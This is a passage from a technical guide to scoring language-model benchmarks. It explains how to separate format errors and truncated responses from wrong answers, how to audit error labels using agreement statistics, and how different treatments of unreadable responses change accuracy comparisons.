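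In the results of Ge and colleagues, the label "instruction following" covers different kinds of failure. It accounted for 46.4% of the reasoning failures of the open-weight model InternVL3.5-241B and 21.1% of those of Gemini-3.1-Pro. Most of InternVL's share consisted of responses that stopped before the model had committed to an answer, so the difference between the two figures may not reflect how well the models obey instructions. On questions about knots, the same label often meant that a model had given an answer that contradicted its own reasoning. A higher token limit might help with the cut-off responses but would not fix the contradictions.

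Barua and colleagues' study of reasoning across languages has a similar difficulty, because its published figures do not separate truncated responses from those missing a boxed answer. Errors in output generation made up 0.7% of the model's errors when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. Barua and colleagues attribute the increase to unstable generation, such as endless repetition, in languages with little training data. A response that repeats endlessly stops only when it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens, so many of these errors may have been truncations.

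### What the stopping reason shows

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, kept format errors and wrong answers apart from the start. They collected 2,550 responses from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models to 150 problems from MATH and 150 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The models ran with thinking mode off. The prompts asked for the reasoning first and then a line beginning "FINAL:".

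For each response, they recorded why it stopped, how long it was, whether it contained a final answer, and whether the extractor could read that answer. They finalized this record before anyone judged whether the answers were correct, so changing the scorer could not alter it. Besides ordinary finished answers, the record distinguishes responses that reached the length limit without a final answer, responses that reached it after giving one, and responses that finished without a readable answer.

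None of the 1,500 responses to the science questions fell into any of these states. The mathematics responses did, as the table shows.

| Models | Token limit | Responses | Hit the limit, no answer | Hit the limit after answering | Finished, no readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,048 | 450 | 49 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 | 300 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 8,192 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

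With the lower limit, 10.9% of the Qwen responses were truncated, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek. The difference is 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.7). The three Qwen models had 16, 16 and 17 truncated responses, so no single model accounts for the difference.

Without the stopping reason, an evaluator could badly overcount format errors. The extractor found no answer in 52 of the 450 Qwen responses, and counting all of them as format errors would give a rate of 11.6%. Only three of the 52 had finished, so the rate of format errors due to missing answers was at most 0.7%. The full rate of format errors may be higher, because the extractor also accepted boxed answers and so did not penalize them for lacking the "FINAL:" line.

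Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens removed all five DeepSeek truncations. Under the original scoring rules, three of the new responses were correct and two were wrong. Five cases are too few to estimate how often a truncated response would have been right, but they show that it isn't safe to assume that all or none would have been. Yang and Hou did not run the Qwen models on the mathematics problems with the higher limit, so it is unknown how many of the 49 truncated responses would have finished.

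### A comparison that changed sign

Yang and Hou also compared the accuracy of the two groups on the mathematics problems, using the 2,048-token limit. With fixed rules for comparing answers, the Qwen models were ahead by 7.89 points, even though they had left far more problems unanswered. Yang and Hou therefore suspected that the rules had rejected correct answers, and sent some of the rejected ones to three judge models. The judges saw the problem, the key and the answer, but not which model had written it. An answer earned credit only if all three accepted it. The DeepSeek models were then ahead by 6.89 points.

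The judges checked 70 of the 75 DeepSeek responses that the rules had marked wrong, but only 24 of the 77 from Qwen. Yang and Hou therefore warn that the reversal reflects the choice of responses to check as well as the change of scorer. If more of one group's responses are rechecked, its score can rise more even if the rules treated both groups alike.

Sorting the responses by stopping reason lets readers estimate how much the unequal checking mattered. They can use the published totals to calculate how many answers the judges accepted and the accuracies after the re-check.

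| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 450 | 300 |
| Marked wrong by the rules | 77 | 75 |
| Of these, truncated without an answer | 49 | 5 |
| Of these, sent to the judges | 24 | 70 |
| Accepted by all three judges | 13 | 53 |
| Accuracy before the re-check (%) | 82.9 | 75.0 |
| Accuracy after the re-check (%) | 85.8 | 92.7 |

The reversal happened mainly because the rules had rejected many more correct answers from DeepSeek than from Qwen. Unequal checking of the rejected answers cannot explain it. Most of the unchecked Qwen responses were cut off before the final answer, so a judge had nothing to check. If the other four had all been correct, the Qwen models would have gained another 0.9 points and still been about 6 points behind.

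The re-check is still an imperfect measure of accuracy. The judges looked only at rejected answers, so any wrong answers that the rules had accepted still counted as correct in both groups. The judges may also make the same mistakes as each other. They marked all 100 control answers correctly, but fixed rules could already decide those cases, and the disputed answers were probably harder to judge.

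The stopping reasons also show that DeepSeek's lead came entirely from truncation. After the re-check, 64 Qwen responses and 22 DeepSeek responses still had no credit. Excluding truncated responses leaves 15 for Qwen and 17 for DeepSeek, or 3.3% and 5.7% of all their responses. With a higher limit, the Qwen models might have been level or ahead, or they might still have failed on the problems that took them longest. On this evidence, the DeepSeek models are still the better choice within a 2,048-token limit, but the results do not show that they are better at mathematics.

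An evaluator can avoid most of these complications by re-checking, for all models, every finished response that the rules rejected. The evaluator should also save the full text of each response. Yang and Hou had not kept it for the original Qwen runs, so they could not read the responses that the judges had missed.

### When the pipeline is at fault

A fault in the evaluator's own software can also make a response unreadable. The software that sends the prompt and saves the output can garble or drop an answer that the model gave correctly. In the saved file, this looks like a format error.

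In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested image-reading models as judges. The models saw pictures from simple grid-world games and had to decide whether the player had completed its mission. A simulator supplied the true outcome.

In a test like this, a fault in the pipeline could produce scores that look like a finding about the model. If the software treats an unreadable verdict as "mission failed", a judge whose output it can't read will appear to reject everything. Some judges do reject nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 accepted only 6% of the successful runs in one of their tests, and they classify it as a judge that nearly always answers "failed". The scores alone would not distinguish such a judge from a broken parser, but Zhang and colleagues track invalid outputs and execution failures separately, which makes it easier to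 tell the two apart.

If one model suddenly shows a high rate of missing answers, the evaluator should inspect the pipeline before labelling any failures, by reading a few raw responses as the service returned them. If the service reports hundreds of generated tokens but the saved text is empty, the software has probably lost the text, perhaps because it saved only one of several output fields. If the raw response contains a correct answer in the required format, the zero is a scoring error, and the evaluator should repair the software and score the saved responses again.

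### Format errors in agent runs

An agent has many more chances to break a format, because it has to write a valid command or tool call at each step and then submit its result. If it corrects a malformed call on the next step, it has lost only a little time, so the evaluator should log the error but not use it to explain the outcome. An agent can also write a correctly formatted call for an impossible action, such as moving a piece through a wall. Ge and colleagues put such moves in a separate category, which accounted for 29.1% of InternVL's failures on interactive puzzles. Instruction following accounted for another 20.6%, or 36 failures, 35 of them truncated responses on a single rope-untangling puzzle. If an agent never submits an answer, the evaluator should apply the same test as for a single response. The run counts as a truncation if the agent ran out of tokens, steps or time, and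 as a format error if it stopped early.

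## Checking that the sorting can be trusted

Two evaluators can sort the same failed responses and report different shares of format errors, so part of any reported share may come from the labelling procedure rather than the model. An evaluator can test for this by having a second person label the same responses independently and checking how often the labels match. The evaluator can also change something arbitrary in the procedure, such as the order of the checks, and see whether the shares change.

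### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 failed responses and label each one "format error" or "other".

| | Rater B: format error | Rater B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: format error | 8 | 4 |
| Rater A: other | 4 | 84 |

The raters agree on 92 of the 100 responses. But each of them chose "other" 88 times, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their labels at random. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, corrects for this:

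κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each rater chose "format error" 12% of the time and "other" 88% of the time, so

*p*ₑ = 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789

κ = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.62.

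If the raters had used the two labels equally often and still disagreed on eight responses, kappa would have been 0.84. It is lower here because format errors are rare. At least one rater saw a format error in 16 responses, but both saw one in only eight. Most of the 92% agreement comes from responses in which neither rater saw a format error.

Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a related coefficient, AC1, when one outcome makes up more than 60% of the cases, because rare classes affect AC1 less than kappa. In this example AC1 would be 0.90. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 values with kappa values. An evaluator who chooses the coefficient after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one, so it is best to publish the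 table of counts, from which readers can calculate either.

When a response can have several labels, the evaluator should treat each label as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate a kappa for each, as *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) did. A single pooled value can hide low agreement on one category. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in teams of AI agents, three annotators labelled 536 cases. Their kappa for one category, repeated or stalled progress, was only 0.374, which led to a clearer rule for applying that category.

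*AlphaDiana* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on reasoning tasks, has 17 error labels, including one for answers that the agent did not deliver in the form the scorer needs. Two people agreed on 86.8% of their labeling decisions, with a kappa of 0.472. Both figures pool all 17 labels, so they do not measure agreement on format errors alone.

### When the order of the tests decides the result

Beesetty tried to measure "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misuses it, and found that the result depended heavily on the labelling. Twelve models attempted grade-school word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable responses. Beesetty used a fixed judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check for evidence of collapse, "format instability" and "reasoning drift", in which an error after a sound start carries through the rest of the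 solution. A program then gave each failed response a single label by testing for collapse first and stopping at the first match.

Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve models. But 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the models. The table gives the range of each category's share across all six testing orders that could change the result.

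| Category | Lowest share (%) | Highest share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 26.4 | 76.4 |
| Drift | 14.9 | 64.7 |
| Format instability | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| None of these | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Whether the format category had any members depended on the order of the tests. Its share fell from 0.9%, or about 14 failures, to zero when the program tested for format last, so all 14 must also have had evidence for another category. The change in share was small only because the category was small to begin with.

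The 0.9% is also a poor estimate of how often models break a format rule. Beesetty imposed a strict format in only one of four rounds of problems, and on only seven of the twelve models. That round had two problems, each in nine languages, so at most 126 responses were subject to the rule. If all 14 failures came from that round, at least 11% of the responses subject to the rule both broke the format and had a wrong answer.

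### Agreement on the answer but not on the reason

Beesetty then checked the judge against native speakers, one for each language, who read 179 responses. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.932). For the 142 responses they considered wrong, they also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. On this, their agreement with the judge was close to chance (κ = 0.093). Raw agreement was only 50.7%, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, so the kappa paradox does not explain the low κ.

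A low kappa could mean that the category is too vague to apply or that the judge applied it badly. To find out, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language relabel the same 142 responses. On the 121 that received a definite label in both rounds, the two sets of human labels agreed fairly well (κ = 0.659), but kappa with the judge was below 0.1 for both sets. People could apply the category, so the low kappa came from the judge or its prompt.

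Beesetty next gave the same judge model the people's instructions, word for word. On the 106 responses to which the judge and both people gave a definite label, the judge's agreement with the second set of human labels rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt had a broader definition and no example. Under it, the judge had to give evidence of every kind of failure, which may have encouraged it to find some, and had to compare the response with the answer key. Beesetty changed all of this at once, so the experiment does not show which change mattered. Both groups of people had also seen the same example, and they might have agreed less without it.

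Some of the disagreement came from translation errors in the benchmark. In two problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out a clause, so the answer key no longer matched the question and no model got them right. The judge labeled 27 of 32 sampled responses to these versions as collapse, compared with 4 and 8 in the two sets of human labels. If a judge uses one label far more often than people do, evaluators should therefore read the problems where the labels differ before blaming the judge.

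Those two problems were also the only ones with the format rule. A response in Bengali or Chinese that broke the format would have counted as wrong whatever the model did, which makes the study even weaker evidence about format errors. Beesetty also didn't ask the human raters about format, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree that a box is missing. It does show that test order and prompt wording can determine a published breakdown of failures.

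The experts who labelled errors for *EngTrace* agreed much more closely. Three engineers read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, without seeing the model's name. They answered six questions in a fixed order, from whether the model had invented a value or equation to whether it had miscalculated, and stopped at the first yes. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters, was 0.912 overall and 0.835 for the model on which they agreed least.

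Specialists can therefore agree on why an answer is wrong. These specialists knew the subject well and had already certified the benchmark's problems. The fixed order also helped them agree, because it determined which fault to name when a response had several, so their agreement does not show that the shares would stay the same under a different order. The study also cannot show how reliable format labels are, because the scheme had no category for format and the sample left out responses without a readable answer.

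### Why checkable classes are safer

Both studies suggest that a class is more reliable when raters can check it against a stated rule than when they must judge why the reasoning failed. Beesetty's raters agreed with the judge almost perfectly when they could compare the final number with the key. Even two people with the same instructions agreed less well on the reason for the failure. The engineers did better, but each answer required three specialists.

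*EngTrace* also allows a comparison of the two kinds of check. In a separate set of 300 responses that experts had labelled step by step, a program recalculated the arithmetic, and 87.2% of the steps it flagged were real errors. A judge model then checked the steps the program had not flagged for conceptual and calculation errors, and only 64.0% of the steps it flagged were real errors. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the judge did not see the steps that the program had already flagged.

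*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) had AI agents reproduce published social-science results, then labelled the discrepancies automatically. Human reviewers judged 96% of the labels for the type of discrepancy correct, but only 67% of the labels for its source. They were unsure about most of the rest.

A model may apply labels poorly even when people agree on how to use them. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) had two people sort 300 responses into categories of reasoning failure, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.906. The researchers also compared two passes by judge models on another sample. Agreement was 80.6% for skipped steps but zero for the 36 cases labelled as an early error that carried through.

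A program can check for most format errors and truncations by recording whether a response hit its token limit and whether it contains a box. Some cases still need a human reader, for example to decide whether two stated answers conflict. A program can also apply a bad rule consistently, such as one that misses "Answer:" in bold type, so people should compare a sample of its labels with the wording of the prompt.

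This is a reason to report format errors, truncations and wrong answers as the main breakdown, and to treat any finer breakdown of the wrong answers as provisional until its labels pass a check. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a linear algebra test, excludes error categories with less than 70% agreement from its analysis.

### Auditing the labels

Evaluators should allow several labels per failed response, because with only one, the share of format errors depends on which fault they check first. Suppose that of 100 failures, 6 have the right answer in the wrong format, 9 have a wrong answer in the wrong format, and 85 have a wrong answer in the right format. With one label per response, format errors make up 15% of the failures if the evaluator checks format first and 6% if the evaluator checks the answer first. Recording both faults preserves both figures. An evaluator who still needs single labels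 for a chart should derive them from the recorded faults in every possible order and publish the range, which doesn't require rereading the responses.

**Audits should sample passes as well as failures.** An audit of failures alone can find correct answers that the scorer rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted. In *EngTrace*, experts agreed with the scorer in 160 of 166 readings of answers it had marked correct and in 75 of 86 readings of answers it had marked wrong. The scorer wrongly accepted one answer that gave a waiting time of 3.44 minutes, when the correct value rounds to 3.45. Audits should still check failures more closely, since rejected correct answers can be common. In *AlphaDiana*, six of 60 recorded failures were correct or equivalent answers.

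If the audit covers a larger share of the failures than of the passes, the evaluator has to weight the results. Suppose a model has 900 passes and 100 failures, and the auditor reads 50 of each and finds that one of the passes and ten of the failures have the wrong verdict. At those rates, 18 of the 900 passes and 20 of the 100 failures would be wrong. The scorer's estimated error rate is therefore 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%, rather than the 11% found in the audited sample.

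**Raters should not see the model's name or the existing labels.** A rater who expects a model to be careless with formats may judge its unclear cases more harshly, and seeing the program's label can have a similar effect. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), a study outside mathematics, sampled equal numbers of automatic positives and negatives from each batch of responses, and its two coders didn't see the automatic labels or each other's.

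The raters need to see the whole response. Beesetty shortened some reviewers' copies to about 4,000 characters, and in two cases this removed the final answer and the reviewer reported that there was none. In an audit of format errors, the same mistake would lead raters to record errors that the model never made.

**The evaluator should audit every model at the same rate**, reading the same share of each model's passes and the same share of each model's failures. Unequal checking complicated Yang and Hou's comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek. Using the same problems for every model also prevents differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison.

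### How many responses to read

The number depends on how precise the share has to be. For a simple random sample, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected share, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose the evaluator expects about 5% of a model's responses to contain a format error and wants to estimate the share to within 2 percentage points. Then

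*n* = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.

With only 100 responses, the margin would be about 4.3 points, nearly as large as the share. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 1,825 responses. If two models each have a separate sample of 456 responses, the margin on the difference between their shares is about 2.8 points, so the audit could easily miss a real difference of 2 points.

A program can check every response for a missing box, so the evaluator needs a sample this large only when people have to assign the label. A smaller sample is also enough when the evaluator only wants to describe one finished run. In a single run of MATH-500, about 239 of the 500 responses give the same margin, because they cover nearly half of the run.

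The formula assumes that the responses are independent. Sixteen attempts at the same problem provide less information than one attempt at each of 16 problems, since a model that leaves out the box once may do so every time, so the evaluator should spread the sample over as many problems as possible. Even then, 456 responses would contain only about 23 format errors, too few for a precise kappa on that class. A second rater should label all the suspected format errors and a random sample of the rest, and the evaluator should apply the same weighting before calculating agreement for the whole run.

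## Calculating and reporting accuracy with format errors separated

After sorting the responses and auditing the labels, an evaluator can calculate all the usual scores from four counts, one for each combination of whether a response follows the answer instruction and whether its final answer is correct.

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the answer instruction | *a* | *b* |
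| Does not obey it | *c* | *d* |

For a benchmark of *N* items with one response each:

- *Strict accuracy*, *S* = *a* / *N*, is the share of items answered correctly in the required format.
- *Lenient accuracy*, *L* = (*a* + *c*) / *N*, also gives credit for a right final answer elsewhere, as long as a published rule says where the scorer may look.
- *Compliance rate*, *C* = (*a* + *b*) / *N*, is the share of responses that obey the answer instruction.
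- *Conditional accuracy*, *K* = *a* / (*a* + *b*), is the accuracy among compliant responses only.
- *Format loss*, *L* − *S* = *c* / *N*, is the share of items on which the model lost credit only because of the format.

Truncated responses belong in *d*. They count toward 1 − *C* because they never followed the answer instruction, so 1 − *C* is usually higher than the rate of format errors. They don't add to the format loss, because they contain no final answer that a tolerant scorer could credit.

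The strict and lenient scores should use the same comparison step. Otherwise the gap between them also includes scorer misses, as Hugging Face's average gain did.

Two identities connect these scores. Multiplying the compliance rate by the conditional accuracy cancels *a* + *b* and leaves the strict accuracy:

*S* = *C* × *K*

A model can therefore lose strict accuracy by following the format less often or by getting more of its compliant answers wrong. If *R* = *c* / (*c* + *d*) is the accuracy within the non-compliant responses, then

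*L* = *S* + (1 − *C*) × *R*

### A ranking that flips

Suppose two models, P and Q, each answer 1,000 items. P gives 960 compliant responses, of which 700 are right. Of its 40 noncompliant responses, 20 state the right answer. Q gives 800 compliant responses, of which 640 are right. Of its 200 noncompliant responses, 110 state the right answer.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate (%) | 96.0 | 80.0 |
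| Strict accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Lenient accuracy (%) | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Conditional accuracy (%) | 72.9 | 80.0 |
| Format loss (points) | 2.0 | 11.0 |

P gives more correct answers in the required format, so it leads by 6 points on strict accuracy, but Q solves more of the problems and leads by 3 points on lenient accuracy. These leads add up to 9 points, which is the difference between the models' format losses. Which model should rank higher depends on whether the format should count.

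Q leads P by 7.1 points in conditional accuracy, more than twice its lead in lenient accuracy, because conditional accuracy excludes each model's non-compliant responses, which were less accurate than the rest. Q was right in 80% of its compliant responses but only 55% of its 200 non-compliant ones, so excluding those 200 raises its score 5 points above its lenient accuracy. P had only 40 non-compliant responses, and excluding them raises its score by just 0.9 points.

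The two conditional scores also cover different problems. If a model tends to break the format on hard problems, as Kwon and colleagues' results suggest, its conditional accuracy is measured on an easier set. The evaluator could compare P and Q on only the items where both followed the format (between 760 and 800 of them). That would make the comparison fairer, but the result would no longer describe the whole benchmark.

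### When nobody has read the non-compliant responses

An evaluator who hasn't read the non-compliant responses knows only that *R* lies between 0 and 1. Lenient accuracy therefore lies between *S* and *S* + (1 − *C*), which is 70.0 to 74.0% for P and 64.0 to 84.0% for Q. Q could be anywhere from 10 points behind P to 14 points ahead, so these figures don't show which model solves more problems.

The stopping reasons can narrow the range before anyone reads the responses. Suppose they show that 8 of P's non-compliant responses and 50 of Q's hit the token limit before a final answer. Those responses can't earn credit, so the upper limits fall to 73.2% for P and 79.0% for Q. Reading a sample narrows the range further. If the evaluator reads 50 of Q's other 150 non-compliant responses and finds the right answer in 37, the estimate of Q's lenient accuracy is 75.1%, plus or minus about 1.5 points.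 P has only 32 such responses, so the evaluator can read them all.

Similar bounds help when a benchmark publishes a compliance rate beside an accuracy figure that already counts correct off-format answers. Srivastava and colleagues publish both figures for 53 models. Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 86.5% and an instruction-following rate of 99.3%, while Qwen3-32B has 84.1% and 93.1%. If the instruction-following rate is the share of responses with the required box, strict accuracy is at least 85.8% for the 14B model and at least 77.2% for the 32B model. The 14B model's lead of 2.4 points could therefore be anywhere from 1.7 to 9.3 points under strict scoring. Calculating it exactly would require knowing how many of each model's correct answers were in a box.

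### What studies do with unreadable responses

The simplest choice is to count format errors as wrong answers. Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, tested three small models on 1,902 mathematics problems. They classified each response as correct, wrong, an extraction failure or a hard failure such as a timeout, and counted both kinds of failure as incorrect. This method scores every model on the same problems, but it understates how often a model solves them if some responses that failed extraction contain the right answer.

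Powers and colleagues also used their categories to explain why one model, Phi3, scored only 2.5% on Grade 8 mathematics. Few extractions had failed, so they concluded that its answers were mostly wrong, though they warned that the prompt format might have played a part. The low number of failed extractions is weaker evidence than it looks, because their extractor could fall back on numbers and other patterns in the text and so would seldom return nothing. All three models also scored lower on the Grade 8 problems than on calculus or advanced probability, which might point to a fault in the scorer or the answer key. Reading a few dozen of the responses that scored zero would help to show whether their answers were actually wrong.

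Other studies retry unreadable responses and drop any that remain. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, gave models 626 assessments that required them to follow a set of official rules to judge whether a clinical trial's design could have biased its result. The software retried any response with malformed JSON or an invalid answer code, and the scores covered only responses it could parse. The main measure was the share of assessments in which the model's answers obeyed the rules at every level.

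The number of parsed assessments ranged from 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top-scoring model, to all 626 for several others. The published percentages and counts are enough to recalculate the scores over all 626.

| Model | Parsed | Published score (%) | If all the missing ones failed (%) | If all the missing ones passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 554 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 625 | 38.4 | 38.3 | 38.5 |

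Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first under any assumption about the missing responses, but its lead could be as small as 1.4 points instead of the published 6.7. Huang and colleagues also worried that readers might blame formatting for some models' near-zero scores. Dropped responses cannot explain Llama 3.3 70B's score of zero, because all 626 of its assessments were parsed.

Retrying also introduces bias, because a model that needs several attempts can get the same score as one that complied immediately. Suppose P and Q each get one retry on their non-compliant items, comply at the same rate as before, and are right on those items as often as before. P's strict accuracy rises to 71.9% and Q's to 72.8%, which reverses their ranking. Scoring with retries is fair only if the real system also retries.

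A fourth option is to count unreadable responses in some metrics and leave them out of others. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a statement written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, meant the same as a mathematical claim in ordinary language. Of the 197 pairs, 110 did not match. They calculated accuracy over all 197 pairs and counted a missing judgment as wrong. They calculated precision and recall for detecting mismatches, and F1, which combines the two, over only the readable judgments.

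One prompt required a single word and the other a long analysis in JSON. For the small model Gemma 4 E4B, the metrics moved in opposite directions. The rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures.

| Gemma 4 E4B | Single-word prompt | JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Readable judgments | 188 | 42 |
| Accuracy over all 197 (%) | 49.2 | 13.7 |
| Accuracy among readable judgments (%)* | 51.6 | 64.3 |
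| F1 among readable judgments | 0.326 | 0.667 |
| Mismatches found, out of 110* | 22 | 15 |
| F1 if a missing judgment counts as a missed mismatch* | 0.312 | 0.233 |

With the JSON prompt, F1 doubled although the model found fewer mismatches. Qiu and colleagues warn readers not to take the higher F1 as an improvement across the full set, and they print the number of readable judgments beside it. They also note that the results don't show why judgments were missing. Some models may have ignored the output rules, while others may have run out of context, so the number of missing judgments is not a count of format errors.

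Applied to P and Q, the options give these accuracies, in percent.

| Treatment of non-compliant responses | P | Q | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70.0 | 64.0 | Understates how often the model solves the problem |
| Drop | 72.9 | 80.0 | Favours a model that loses the format on hard problems |
| Retry once, then count as wrong | 71.9 | 72.8 | Hides failures on the first attempt |
| Read under a published rule | 72.0 | 75.0 | Overstates what strict software would receive |

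Treating format errors differently across metrics does not avoid any of these biases. It is safe only if readers can see how many responses each metric covers.

### When a readable mistake costs more

So far, an unreadable response and a readable wrong answer have both scored zero. They can have very different consequences for someone who uses the model's output. Software can detect an unreadable response and query the model again, but it will usually accept a wrong answer in the right format.

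Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, built their evaluation around this difference. They trained two small models to turn customers' pizza orders into structured data, using six output formats for the same content. The test set had 1,357 orders written by people, and every order ended in exactly one of four outcomes:

correct + silent error + unparseable + refused = 100%

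A *silent error* is output that the software can parse but that does not match the order, so the customer gets the wrong pizza. In a *refusal*, the model rejects a real order because it was also trained to turn away requests that were not on the menu. Ahmed and colleagues set the token limit high enough to avoid cutting off any correct output. The table gives percentages for the Qwen model in four of the formats.

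| Output format | Correct | Silent error | Unparseable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 81.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Nested brackets | 85.8 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Short symbols | 79.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Plain words | 87.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

JSON almost always parsed, so judging by format errors alone would favor it, but it produced more than three times as many silent errors as plain words. Plain words and nested brackets had no statistically significant difference in accuracy, but brackets produced more than twice as many silent errors. Much of that gap came from requests such as "no onions", which the plain-word format expresses roughly as a customer would.

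The same breakdown makes Q look better than its strict accuracy does. If the user's software can read only compliant responses, P gives 260 readable wrong answers and 40 unreadable responses, while Q gives 160 and 200. Let *w* be the penalty for a readable wrong answer and *u* the penalty for an unreadable response. P's total penalty is 260*w* + 40*u* and Q's is 160*w* + 200*u*, so Q's is lower whenever *w* is more than 1.6 times *u*.

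This is also the proper use of conditional accuracy, which estimates how likely an answer is to be right once the software has accepted it (80.0% for Q and 72.9% for P). It doesn't show how many of the problems a model can solve. An unreadable response does little harm only if the system can respond to it, such as by retrying or passing the case to a person.

### Small losses near the ceiling

As a model's accuracy rises, the same format loss makes up a larger share of its errors. The share of errors due to format alone is the format loss divided by 1 − *S*. For P this is 2 points out of 30, or 7%, and for Q it is 11 out of 36, or 31%. At a strict accuracy of 97%, one point of format loss is a third of all errors.

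Suppose one model has a strict accuracy of 97% and another has 98%. If the first loses one point to format errors and the second loses none, both solve 98% of the problems and differ only in how they present the answers. Judged by strict accuracy alone, the second would seem to make a third fewer errors.

The number of failures can be very small. In Powers and colleagues' tests, Qwen3:4b scored 97.4% on 884 probability problems, leaving 23 marked wrong. If nine of those were format errors with the right answer, they would account for about one percentage point of accuracy and 39% of the model's failures. One person can read all 23 in an afternoon, so there is no need to estimate the share of format errors from a sample.

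### Testing whether a difference is real

When two models answer the same items, the evaluator should compare them item by item. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the items on which they differ. If only P is right on *u* items and only Q is right on *v*, the usual version with a continuity correction is

χ² = (|*u* − *v*| − 1)² / (*u* + *v*)

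A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that under strict scoring only P is right on 180 items and only Q on 120. Then χ² is 59² / 300 = 11.6, and the probability of a gap at least this large by chance is about 0.0007. If the counts under lenient scoring are 135 and 165, χ² is 29² / 300 = 2.8, and the probability is about 0.09. P's lead under strict scoring is significant, but Q's lead under lenient scoring could be due to chance.

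A margin of error is more informative than the test alone. For a difference of (*u* − *v*) / *N*, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)² / *N*) / *N*

P's strict lead is then 6.0 ± 3.4 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent instead of paired would widen the margin to ±4.1 points.

The same method can test whether the models differ in format loss. P lost 20 right answers to format errors and Q lost 110. If no item is among both models' losses, the difference is 9.0 points, give or take 2.2. The evidence that Q loses more to format errors is much stronger than the evidence that Q is better at the problems.

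When two scorers grade the same saved responses and the lenient one accepts everything the strict one accepts, all the disagreements go the same way. For Q the counts are 110 and 0, so a significant result on McNemar's test shows only that the lenient scorer is more lenient. The format loss on these responses is 11.0 points, and the margin of error, about 1.9 points, is useful for predicting the loss on similar problems. Rule-based scorers and judge models can disagree in both directions, but even then the test shows only which scorer accepts more answers, and an audit is needed to find out which is right.

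Testing several comparisons at once increases the chance of a false positive. Powers and colleagues tested three pairs of models on each dataset and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3 and the next by 2, and leaves the largest unchanged. All nine differences remained significant. An evaluator who tests both strict and lenient accuracy also has two chances to find a difference, and should state in advance which measure is the main one.

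For evaluations with repeated attempts, a *paired bootstrap* is more suitable than McNemar's test, which requires one result per item. The evaluator averages each model's attempts on each item, samples items at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the models, and repeats the sampling and recalculation thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences gives the 95% confidence interval. Ahmed and colleagues resampled both the test orders and their five training runs per format 10,000 times, and chose this method before looking at any results.

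Repeated runs matter most on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. The standard deviation across runs was 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest variation on small sets such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so one unboxed answer in a single run can look like a real difference. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

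However, repeating runs on the same problems still leaves doubt about how a model would do on similar problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends adding generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, to the evaluator's tools for measuring such uncertainty. It illustrates them with results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and finds them often more precise than current techniques.

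Combining attempts can also hide format errors. Suppose a model solves every problem but boxes the answer only 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. Its strict accuracy is 80% on one attempt, but its score is 99.8% if a problem counts as solved when any of four attempts passes.

### A reporting checklist

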